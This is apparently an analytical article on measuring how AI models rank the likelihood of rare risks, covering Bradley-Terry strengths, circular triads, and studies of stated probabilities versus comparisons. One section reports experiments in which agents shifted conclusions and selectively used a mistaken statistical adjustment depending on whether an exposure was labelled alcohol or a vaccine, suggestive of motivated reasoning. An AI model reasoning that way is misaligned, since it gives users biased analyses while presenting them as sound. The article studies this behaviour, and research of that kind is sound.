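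The pooled strengths also don't show where the disagreement came from. The three choices of a over b might be scattered at random, or they might all come from one version of the question. The Bradley–Terry model also produces an order even when the choices are circular. The next section tests for circular choices directly.

### Why a strength ratio is not a ratio of probabilities

The 14.7 measures how reliably the model chooses b over a. It does not mean that the model considers a cyber attack about fifteen times as likely as biological misuse.

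A model with steady estimates of 0.0011 for b and 0.0010 for a would choose b all 54 times if it always picked the larger. So would a model with estimates of 0.04 and 0.0001. The Bradley–Terry model gives both the same strength ratio, although the estimate for b is 1.1 times the estimate for a in the first case and 400 times in the second.

The stronger reading requires an extra assumption, that a model chooses events in proportion to their probabilities:

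Pr(b chosen over a) = p(b) / (p(b) + p(a))

Strengths would then be proportional to probabilities, and the model with estimates of 0.0011 and 0.0010 would choose b only 52% of the time, or about 28 times out of 54. There is little reason to expect this, since a model whose estimates rank b higher has no reason to choose the other event 48% of the time when asked which is more likely.

A looser assumption is that the model compares the logarithms of the two probabilities with some random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with scale σ, the difference in log-strength equals ln(p(b)/p(a)) / σ. Three values of σ give very different readings of the same 51 to 3 result:

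| Scale of the error, σ | Implied ratio of p(b) to p(a) |
|---|---|
| 0.035 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 216 |

We can't determine from the choices between b and a which row is right. An experimenter could estimate σ from reference events, for example by checking how often the model ranks six straight heads above seven. This helps only if the errors are equally large for coins and AI catastrophes, which is doubtful because a model can calculate the coin probabilities exactly.

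### The same data under different labels

In medicine, all four agents ranked alcohol first and the vaccine last. They ranked fraud in Venezuela above fraud in the United States, and success for Turkey above success for China. They ranked the unnamed case in the middle, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked state A's success last.

For the second stage, Yang generated ten artificial datasets per domain and presented each under three labels. The numbers stayed the same, but a column could be called "vaccinated" in one version and "alcohol_use" in another. Each of the four agents analysed every dataset five times under every label, making 1,800 runs, and each run ended with an estimate and a yes-or-no conclusion. Yang designed the data so that different analytical choices, many of them defensible, would lead to different answers.

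The medical data described 20,000 patients, and the exposure raised the risk of cancer. Adjusting for the patients' characteristics before the exposure gives an odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that the odds of cancer are nearly twice as high among exposed patients. Adjusting for the clinic visits and medications recorded after the exposure is a mistake because it removes part of the effect.

Three agents usually concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was labelled as alcohol, but usually not when it was labelled as the vaccine. The share of "yes" answers was higher for alcohol by 84 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2 (100% against 12%). GPT-5.6 Sol had also ranked alcohol above the vaccine, but the label made no difference to its yes-or-no answers.

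The election question asked whether fraud had shifted the margin by more than 0.5 percentage points; in the data, the shift was about 0.9. The geopolitical question asked whether the probability of success exceeded 0.5; the true value was 0.58 in data that combined 843 historical cases, expert assessments and simulations. Conclusions generally followed the elicited ranking in both domains, though the gaps were smaller than in medicine. GPT-5.6 Sol was again the exception in geopolitics, where its yes-or-no answers did not change, and it showed a limited effect in elections.

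Across the twelve combinations of agent and domain, Yang finds that larger differences in log-strength went with larger differences in conclusions. This trend may partly reflect differences between the domains, because medicine had both wide separation in the rankings and the largest gaps in conclusions. The size of a log-strength difference also means little once a model's answers are nearly unanimous.

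The labels also differ in more than likelihood. Developers may train models to be cautious about medical misinformation, so a model could avoid concluding that a vaccine causes cancer because the claim is sensitive. Yang did not change a model's ranking to see whether its conclusions would change, so his results show only a correlation between the two.

### Using a prior and protecting it

Following the ranking is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose some evidence is five times as likely if an exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with a 90% probability of harm should end at about 98%, and someone who began with 1% should end at about 5%. They can analyse the data in the same way and still give opposite answers. Yang distinguishes this from motivated reasoning, in which an agent searches for or selects evidence to protect the conclusion it already favoured.

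To tell them apart, he ran a second medical experiment in which the exposure had no effect, but the mistaken adjustment for later visits and medications made it look harmful. An agent that thought the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol should use it more for vaccines in both experiments. An agent protecting its prior should use it more for vaccines in the first experiment, where it hides harm, and more for alcohol in the second, where it creates apparent harm. The table gives the share of runs in which the last analysis an agent tried included the mistaken adjustment.

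| | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccine | No effect: alcohol | No effect: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Three agents reversed in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts, most clearly GLM-5.2. Claude's reversal is slight, at four runs out of fifty (8%) against two (4%). The amount of extra work shows the same pattern. When the harm was real, Claude ran an average of 4.5 further commands after finding the correct analysis under the vaccine label, against 1.1 under the alcohol label. In the experiment without an effect, the order reversed for three of the four agents, but Claude's averages barely differed (1.5 and 1.7).

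Claude's final answers suggest that both processes occurred. When the harm was real, Claude preferred the mistaken adjustment in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs. When there was no effect, it never preferred that adjustment, but it still declared alcohol harmful in 24% of runs and the vaccine harmful in none, although its average odds ratios for the two were nearly identical. In these no-effect runs, the label seems to have affected how Claude interpreted the estimate, which is compatible with ordinary use of a prior.

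Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. It is weaker in the election and geopolitical tasks, and he ran the reversed experiment only in medicine.

Clearer instructions reduced the effect of the label without removing it. GLM-5.2 found the vaccine harmful in 12% of the original runs where the harm was real. This rose to 28% when the prompt specified that the aim was to estimate the exposure's total causal effect, and to 46% when the materials also made clear that the visits and medications came after the exposure. The rate for alcohol stayed at 100%.

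### Whether decisions fit stated probabilities

Yang compares a ranking with conclusions drawn from new data. Other researchers have tested the more direct link between the probability a model states for a case and its decision about that case.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease from a short description of the patient. Each model gave a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers derived two conditions that should hold for a wide class of roughly rational decision-makers, without assuming that they knew how the models weighed different errors.

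The first is that the stated probability should contain all the model's information about the diagnosis. Suppose a model states 30% for two groups of patients but tends to diagnose the disease only in the group where it is more common. Its decisions then use information that its stated probabilities leave out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

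The second condition requires decisions to shift consistently towards diagnosing the disease as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly met it, and six were compatible with a weaker version, in which decisions may stay the same but never shift away from the diagnosis. Only Llama violated it, in the task about fever. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily state probabilities that were coherent with one another, so coherence and agreement with decisions need separate tests.

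Noise may explain part of the failure on the first condition. If a stated probability varies from run to run, a decision provides a second measurement of the same underlying judgement, so it will add some information. The method in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) allows for this noise. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked three questions about likelihood and thirteen about decisions. They then tested whether a single inferred number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict held-back answers.

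The prediction worked for the most capable models. On the main measure, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, it scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for these models, where guessing would score 0.5. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined for the best models, but considerably less for weak ones.

Smolin and Wilder also put the same decision to models in three equivalent forms. A model might be told to act if the probability was at least 10%, to decide whether to accept a bet that wins nine points or loses one, or to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra acted at close to the instructed threshold in all three forms. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability than they used in the other two forms.

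Models' actions match their stated beliefs less closely in tasks that require a series of moves. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models playing games with hidden information for an action and then for their beliefs about the hidden state. It measured how much more often than chance the action was a best response to those beliefs. Where the action depended on the state of the game, the margin was 0.19 for a Qwen model, 0.17 for a Mistral model and −0.04 for an OLMo model. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because the belief question specified an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the action question described no opponent.

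Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They decoded its beliefs about its position from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Given those beliefs, the model lost an average of 0.467 in value by not taking the best move when it had to move at once, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The size of this gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

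### What a ranking can predict about behaviour

An elicited ranking often predicts the direction of a model's conclusions. In Yang's experiment, it did so for three of the four agents in medicine, where the propositions were far apart in likelihood. But GPT-5.6 Sol had a clear ranking and still reached the same conclusion under every label, so a ranking alone doesn't show how much a model will rely on it.

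The ranking may also change while a model works. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and state probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. A ranking from short questions in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one that guides a long analysis.

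For rare events, whether to act depends on the size of a probability as well as its rank. As the first section showed, the same ranking of the five risks can fit a 0.04% or a 16% probability of a cyber attack. A model told to raise an alarm at 5% would raise it only in the second case. Smolin and Wilder's lowest threshold was 5%, so their results don't show whether models can follow a threshold of 0.1%, which means treating a missed catastrophe as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. At most, a ranking predicts which of two risks a model would address first, and only if the model rates them equally harmful and equally costly to prevent.

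## Cyclic rankings: testing whether pairwise answers form an order

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model 54 times about each pair of three risks. The model chooses a cyber attack (b) over biological misuse (a) 50 times, and biological misuse over military use (d) 50 times, but it chooses military use over a cyber attack 30 times. The majority answers form a cycle, so no order fits all three. The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section still ranks the risks b, a, d. This order follows their total wins of 74, 54 and 34, because every pair has the same number of questions. The fitted strengths predict that the AI model will choose b over d 74% of the time, but it chose b only 44% of the time.

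If the model had given each of the three circular answers 50 times out of 54, the fitted strengths would all be equal, as they would be for a model that answered at random. This means transitivity has to be checked in the answers themselves, because the fitted strengths can't show it.

### Counting circular triads

Three events form a circular triad if the judge ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. In 1940 the statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith turned the number of circular triads into a score, the coefficient of consistency:

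ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Here T is the number of circular triads in a set of answers with one answer per pair. T_max is the largest possible T for n events, which is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is 1 if the answers form an order and 0 if T equals T_max.

Adding chemical misuse (f) and disinformation (g) to the five risks gives seven events, with 21 pairs and 35 triads, of which at most 14 can be circular. If the answers fit the order b, a, d, c, e, f, g, except that the model ranks e above b, then b and e form a circular triad with each of the three events between them (a, d and c). So T is 3, and ζ is 1 − 3/14, or about 0.79. One odd answer lowers ζ this much because b and e are far apart in the order. If the model had only swapped the neighbours b and a, the answers would form a different order with no circular triads.

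A ζ of 0.79 is weaker evidence of an order than it looks, because random answers also score above zero. The three pairwise answers about any three events can combine in eight ways, two of them circular, so random answers make a quarter of triads circular on average. For seven events, that gives an average ζ of 0.375, and about 3% of random answer sets reach 0.79 or more. Random answers look more consistent when there are fewer events. For the five risks, their average ζ is 0.5, and 12% of random answer sets form a perfect order. For three events, as in each of Yang's domains, 75% of random answer sets form a perfect order.

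### Households and patients

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used ζ to test three small models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. The models compared homeless households in St. Louis with one another (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people), and did the same for 500 patients arriving at a Boston emergency department.

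The model was asked which patient should be seen first and which household was more vulnerable. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years of receiving help now, so the household task asks for comparative likelihood judgements. It differs from judging AI catastrophes because the outcome is fairly common and the model sees a detailed questionnaire about each household.

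Each model compared a random 40% of the pairs, and Pokharel and colleagues estimated ζ from the triads in which the model had compared all three pairs. They then repeated the process with a fresh sample of pairs and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

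| | Llama: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Families | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For single adults, Llama scored 0.93 on ζ and 0.90 on τ, and DeepSeek scored 0.84 and 0.85. With hundreds of items, ζ is close to one minus four times the share of circular triads. ζ values from 0.79 to 0.93 therefore mean about 2% to 5% of triads were circular, well below the 25% expected from random answers.

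### Consistency within a run and between runs

A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. A model that used a new order of the risks in each run, and answered every question in that run consistently with it, would have a ζ of 1 and a τ near 0. A model that always gave the same circular answers would have a low ζ but produce the same ranking every time.

Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this split. Llama had the highest ζ on every dataset, while Qwen had the highest τ. Qwen's lead in τ is clear for families, where its two rankings put 96.5% of pairs in the same order. For young people and patients, the lead is only about 0.001, which is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

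Agreement between runs also depends on how many comparisons include each item. In simulations with ζ held at 0.5, agreement rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100. In a list of five or seven risks, each risk appears in few comparisons, so a stable ranking needs many repeats of each question. Repeats won't remove the cycles if the model's underlying judgements are circular.

### Telling noise from real cycles

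A circular triad in one run may be just noise. Suppose a model chooses b over a 60% of the time, a over d 60% of the time, and b over d 65% of the time. These rates fit the order b, a, d. But if a researcher asks about each pair once, the three answers will be circular 23% of the time.

The remedy is to estimate how often the model makes each choice and test whether those frequencies fit an order. Small counts can still mislead. If a model rates A likelier than B, B likelier than C, and C likelier than A in 11 of 20 trials each, its true frequencies could easily all be 50%. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses Bayes factors to compare how well a transitive statistical model and an unrestricted one account for the counts.

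Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling noise by reading the probability of each answer from the model's first token. They asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of scenarios of decreasing severity and presented every pair in both orders, giving 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

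Two tests, one lenient and one strict, check whether each set fits a single order. The lenient test requires the model to choose the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair, so a set can fail because of one pair that the model decides by 51% to 49%. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. Random majority answers about seven items would form an order only 0.24% of the time, so the models' choices have structure. The strict test raises the required probability to 0.9, and only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the lenient test in nine of its twelve sets and the strict test in none.

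These results concern values rather than likelihoods. One of two events is usually more likely than the other, which could help make the answers consistent, but there is no such fact about whether disloyalty is worse than unfairness. The same method would work for the five risks without changes, as long as the model's developer gives access to token probabilities.

### Several orders in one model

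Majority answers can be circular even if every individual judgement comes from a proper order. Suppose a model answers from the order b, a, d a third of the time, from a, d, b a third of the time, and from d, b, a a third of the time. It will choose b over a, a over d, and d over b, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one model's repeated answers in place of the votes.

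Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures of orders, and only 13 of the 60 sets fitted one. In any such mixture, for any three options x, y and z, the probability of choosing x over y, plus that of choosing y over z, minus that of choosing x over z, cannot exceed 1. A model that always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time, fails this test even though it passes the lenient single-order test.

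Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report evidence more favourable to mixtures. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four domains. Two domains were matters of taste or morals (jokes and whom a runaway car should hit) and two were factual (the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes). If a model had one score per item plus independent noise, its choices would satisfy a stricter rule than transitivity. When it chose x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it would choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and the order of presentation fixed. A statistical model with several orders often predicted held-back comparisons better than one with a single order.

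Wasson and colleagues tested whether the probabilities fit a mixture exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicts better than a single order. Both results count against treating every cycle as random error around one ranking.

The factual domains are the closest to likelihood judgements, and their inconsistencies were concentrated around particular items. One DeepSeek model placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in some of its inferred orders and 41st in the main one. Triads that included Denver broke the stricter rule 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Among the five risks, loss of control could cause similar inconsistencies if a model sometimes interprets it as a takeover by a superintelligence and sometimes as a malfunctioning trading program.

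Averaging can hide these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the lenient test and the mixture test, with nearly the same order of principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled order matched none of the orders in the separate sets. Yang's log-strengths pool nine versions of the question, so their order could in principle also result from pooling. Testing each version separately before pooling would rule this out.

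### Cycles in other kinds of judgement

Most research on cycles concerns models that judge the quality of texts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted violations of transitivity for each document and found a median of zero for every judge, but severe inconsistency in a minority of documents. Averaging over documents would hide this pattern.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 for eight models comparing how engaging six replies to a conversation were. This can't be the share of circular triads as defined above, because six items have 20 triads and at most eight can be circular, a share of 0.40. Perhaps the researchers counted cycles in the answers before correcting for the order of presentation. A model that favours whichever reply comes first can then contradict itself about a single pair, and one triad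 can count twice.

Another measure is the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of answers that one would have to reverse to obtain an order. In the seven-event example, it contains one answer, e over b. Other answer sets with three circular triads, and so the same ζ, need two reversals. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked for preferences between numbers, between baby names and between fictional cities, using 50 wordings of the question. After a majority vote across the wordings, 17% of the answers about numbers, 9% of those about cities and 7% of those about names would have had to be reversed to obtain an order.

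For single wordings about numbers, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 33%. The most consistent wording, "which one would you put first?", produced almost no cycles, apparently because the model took it as a request for numerical order rather than the intended question.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes cleaning up a model's comparisons by deleting a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of answers whose removal leaves no cycles. It argues that the answers in the most cycles are the most likely to be random errors. In the example, e over b is in all three circular triads, so it would be deleted. The argument assumes that errors are independent. If the model ranks e over b every time it is asked, deleting that answer produces an order that doesn't reflect the model's judgements.

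Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles using ladders of outcomes whose order is obvious. One ladder has seven levels of human happiness, from a faint flicker to the most intense ever felt. Models ordered the steps within a ladder correctly 97.3% of the time, according to slides of the same name from MINT, the researchers' laboratory. The researchers then had models choose between each step and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. A model should never become less likely to choose the happiness as it gets more intense. Rankings were monotonic in this sense only 59.5% of the time on average, ranging from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 in its better setting.

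MINT describes any decrease in choice frequency as a cycle, which is too strong. If a model chooses mild happiness over the alligator 90% of the time and strong happiness 80% of the time, its majority choices still form an order. A cycle occurs only if the frequency falls from above 50% to below it. In the example on the slides, each step had 20 trials, so small decreases could also be due to chance.

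It is unclear whether reasoning makes models more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found models less incoherent when they had time to reason. But Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that models judging texts in pairs produced more cycles when they wrote out their reasoning, although their judgements were more accurate.

### The order in which the options appear

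Models often choose an option because of its position. In Blumer and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first of two cities only 39% of the time. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which scenario came first, and the order of the principles or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of them. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

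A model's habit of favouring one position can by itself create cycles. If a model always chose the first option and a researcher asked about each pair once, with the two cases in random order, the winner of each pair would be random. Pokharel and colleagues randomised the order in this way, so position effects may account for some of the inconsistency in their ζ values.

Every pair should therefore be presented in both orders, as in Yang's experiment. Averaging the two results, a common correction that Qian and colleagues use, can hide the effect of order. A model that chooses b over a 55% of the time in either order averages 55%, but so does one that chooses b 95% of the time when b comes first and 15% when it comes second. Only the first model leans towards b, while the second is mostly reacting to position. It is safer to treat a model as having no judgement about a pair if its majority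 answer changes with the order.

Dropping pairs affects ζ. The estimate from incomplete data is unbiased only if the pairs are missing at random, but here the missing pairs will mostly be the close ones, where cycles are most likely. A high ζ is therefore much weaker evidence of a consistent order when half the pairs were dropped than when none were, so reports of ζ should include the share of dropped pairs.

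### Rare events that look almost equally likely

Under the Bradley–Terry model, cycles should occur mainly among events of similar strength. If three events have equal strengths, 25% of single runs will be circular. The share falls to 13% if neighbouring events differ by 1 in log-strength, and to 0.4% if they differ by 3. Pokharel and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models judging texts in which cycles were more common among items of similar quality.

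Some of their evidence seems to point the other way, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the models' noise is independent of how far apart two cases are. In their data, the share of circular triads stayed about constant as the number of households or patients grew, whereas in their Bradley–Terry simulation it falls towards zero. However, they made the smaller groups by drawing cases at random from the full group. A random triad from a random subgroup is a random triad from the full group, so the expected share would be constant for any kind of noise. In the simulation, by contrast, every added item lengthens the whole range.

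Whether rare events are close neighbours depends on how a model compares their probabilities. A model that is sensitive to ratios should easily order 0.1% and 0.01%, which differ by a factor of ten. But if a model represents both only as "very unlikely", they are practically tied. All five risks could then be near neighbours, and cycles should be much more common among them than among everyday events.

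Even if this prediction fails and a model's answers form a single order, that order may not reflect knowledge of the risks. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, three of the seven models gave answers about half-lives that formed a single order, and the researchers suggest that models without the relevant knowledge may settle on one uninformative ranking. A model without knowledge of how likely AI disasters are might also order them consistently by some irrelevant cue.

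No published study appears to have counted circular triads in models' comparisons of rare catastrophes. Asking about each pair of seven events 20 times in each order would take 840 short questions. Adding comparisons between runs of heads of different lengths would help to explain the result. If a model produces cycles among the risks but correctly orders ten, eleven and twelve heads in a row, small probabilities alone do not explain the cycles.

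## Different orders from comparisons, stated numbers and token probabilities

A model's comparisons can form a perfect order and still disagree with its other answers. It might choose a cyber attack over biological misuse as the more likely event, yet in separate conversations put the cyber attack at 0.3% and biological misuse at 0.5%. With more than two events, its token probabilities might give a third order. An analyst who wants "the model's ranking" then has to pick one of these orders or conclude that the model has no single ranking.

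Since nobody can check an order of rare risks, most of the experiments below use rivers, mountains and everyday statements.

### When a model's numbers beat its comparisons

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models are from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and date from 2024 and 2025. They have 1 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

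The questions covered ten attributes: the atomic number of elements, the height of buildings and of mountains, the population of cities and of countries, the hotness of peppers, the social media following of celebrities, the length of rivers, the capacity of stadiums and the enrolment of universities. Each pair appeared in twelve versions, because three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each in both orders. When asking for numbers, the researchers used three wordings and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

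They then calculated three rates:

- pairwise accuracy: how often the comparisons were correct
- numerical accuracy: how often the stated numbers put a pair in the correct order
- internal consistency: how often a comparison agreed with the order of the model's own numbers

Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy. The smallest models compared items barely better than chance. Larger models made better comparisons but did not always state more accurate numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than much larger models but still compared items poorly, because their comparisons often contradicted their numbers.

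A model's comparisons can be less accurate than its stated numbers when the two often disagree. Suppose the numbers order 80% of pairs of events correctly, and the comparisons agree with the numbers 70% of the time, whether or not the numbers are right. The comparisons will then be correct for 62% of pairs, made up of 56% where they agree with correct numbers and 6% where they disagree with wrong ones.

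The scoring slightly favoured stated numbers over pairwise comparisons, which may explain part of the gap between them. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers took the one closest to the truth, to avoid mistaking a date for a population. They also kept one confident estimate out of three, whereas pairwise accuracy averages over all twelve versions of a question. A model that answered seven of the twelve versions correctly for every pair would have a pairwise accuracy of 58%, although a majority vote would get every pair right.

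### Fame, position and association

The scoring does not explain why the comparisons followed cues that have nothing to do with size. Lehmann and colleagues tested three such cues:

- popularity, measured by page views: the model picks the more famous item
- position: the model favours the item in a particular place in the question
- association: the model picks the item whose name appears in similar contexts to words such as "longest" or "tallest"

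These cues often point to the right answer. In nine of the ten datasets, the more famous item was the larger one in 50% to 68% of pairs. For elements, the figure was only 24%, since light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known. To separate the effect of the cues from that of the model's knowledge, the researchers noted whether each of the three cues and the model's own numbers pointed to the right or the wrong answer, and selected pairs so that every combination appeared equally often.

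Position was the strongest cue in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in its favoured position. Accuracy was 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when popularity pointed to the right answer as when it pointed to the wrong one, and about 1.05 to 1.15 times as high for association. For the smallest models, a simple formula using only position, popularity and association predicted the comparisons better than the models' own numbers.

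The larger models tended to follow their numbers when the two estimates were far apart and each stayed similar across wordings, and to follow the cues when the estimates were unreliable. The smallest models hardly made this distinction. Models also answered less accurately when the question asked for the smaller item, but this difference was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3 32B.

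Some of these faults may be weaker in newer models, but Blumer and colleagues still found position effects.

Among the five risks, popularity could lead a model to rank loss of control (c) above accidents in critical systems (e). Stated numbers may not have the same advantage for these risks as they do for rivers. The model has probably read a river's length somewhere, and a comparison can fail simply because the model doesn't retrieve it. No reference work lists the probability of loss of control. If a model has no stored estimate, popularity may affect its stated number as much as its comparison.

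### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering raised the three Qwen3 models' pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their internal consistency by about as much. Consistency still stayed well short of 100%, which suggests that even with reasoning, the models don't always recall both numbers and compare them.

Some of the written reasoning suggests why. The models often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In other cases, the numbers in the reasoning differed from those the model gave when asked directly. When asked for each height separately, Qwen3 32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686 metres. When reasoning about which was lower, it put them at 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so the heights it gave separately were in the wrong order.

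A model can therefore have several estimates of the same quantity, and the question affects which one it uses. For a risk model, it would help to record any probabilities that appear in the reasoning behind a comparison and check them against the ones it states separately.

### Comparing probabilities instead of lengths

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, ran a test that is closer to likelihood judgements. The task was to judge how probable a statement is given a short passage, for instance that a man directing traffic in the snow is a police officer. They expected comparisons to be easier and more reliable than numbers, as people often assume.

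The researchers tested two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained. They gave each model two passages, each paired with a statement, and asked which statement was more probable given its passage. If the answer changed when the pairs were shown in the opposite order, they counted a draw. They combined the results with TrueSkill, a rating system for video game players, which treated each pair as a player and updated its rating after every comparison. They then measured how well the resulting order agreed with people's probability estimates, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

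The correlation was 0.64 using comparisons and 0.69 using stated probabilities for one model, and 0.70 and 0.74 for the other. Individual comparisons agreed with the order of the human estimates about 76% of the time.

The researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages. The model has to understand and weigh two situations, so a comparison takes at least as much reasoning as a single estimate. The result is weaker evidence for stated numbers than the river experiment, because the differences are small, the test used only statements that a passage neither implies nor rules out, and agreement with people is not the same as truth. But it does not support the idea that comparisons are easier for models.

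When models state probabilities as numbers, they tend to repeat a few common values such as 10% and 75%. Three risks that all receive "0.1%" are tied, although the model might order them if it had to choose between them. Wang and colleagues avoid round numbers by training a model to assign probabilities to up to 100 equal intervals between 0 and 1, then averaging the intervals weighted by those probabilities.

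For rare events, a small probability on a high interval can distort this average. Suppose the model puts 99% on the lowest of 100 intervals, with its midpoint at 0.5%, and 1% on an interval with its midpoint at 50.5%. The average is 1.0%, twice the midpoint of the lowest interval. Tiny differences in the probability placed on high intervals could therefore reverse the order of two rare risks. Intervals that get narrower towards zero, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%, would suit rare risks better.

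### A pandemic against a power-grid failure

In another test with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Wang and colleagues found that the model's comparisons were more accurate when the two human estimates were farther apart. Its token probabilities were also less evenly divided between the two answers.

Both findings matter for a question such as "is an engineered pandemic or an AI-caused power-grid failure more likely to kill 1,000 people first?" The two events are as unrelated as the passages in the experiment. The estimate for the pandemic depends on who could make a pathogen and how fast it would spread, while the estimate for the grid failure depends on how operators use AI and how an outage kills people. The two estimates share hardly any reasoning, so comparing the events saves little work over estimating each separately.

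The effect of the gap between two probabilities is harder to interpret. GPT-4o did better when the probabilities were many percentage points apart, but the probabilities of rare events are never that far apart. As with cycles, much depends on whether a model responds to ratios or to differences. In the river experiment, the larger models followed their numbers more often when the ratio between the estimates was larger. This suggests that ratios may matter, but the experiment did not test them against plain differences.

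Wang and colleagues suggest comparing items within groups that share a context, and their training results offer some indirect support. After they trained a model with human labels for pairs that shared a context, such as two endings to the same story, its stated probabilities for each alternative separately ordered the alternatives better. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.9% to 89.3%, on a cause-and-effect test outside this training.

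An experimenter could first compare a cyber attack on a power grid with an accident in the same grid, since people would die in the same ways and only the cause differs. The experimenter would make fewer comparisons between groups, such as a pandemic against a grid failure, and would check each one against separately stated numbers. Comparisons with coin tosses, which are used as reference events, have the same problem as those between groups, because coin tosses are unrelated to every risk. But the probability of a coin toss is known, so only the probability of the risk has to be estimated.

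### Impossible sentences with higher probabilities than possible ones

Token probabilities seem to avoid the problems of questioning a model, because one can read off how probable the model makes a sentence describing an event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these probabilities at least separate improbable events from impossible ones. It used base models, which have only learned to continue text.

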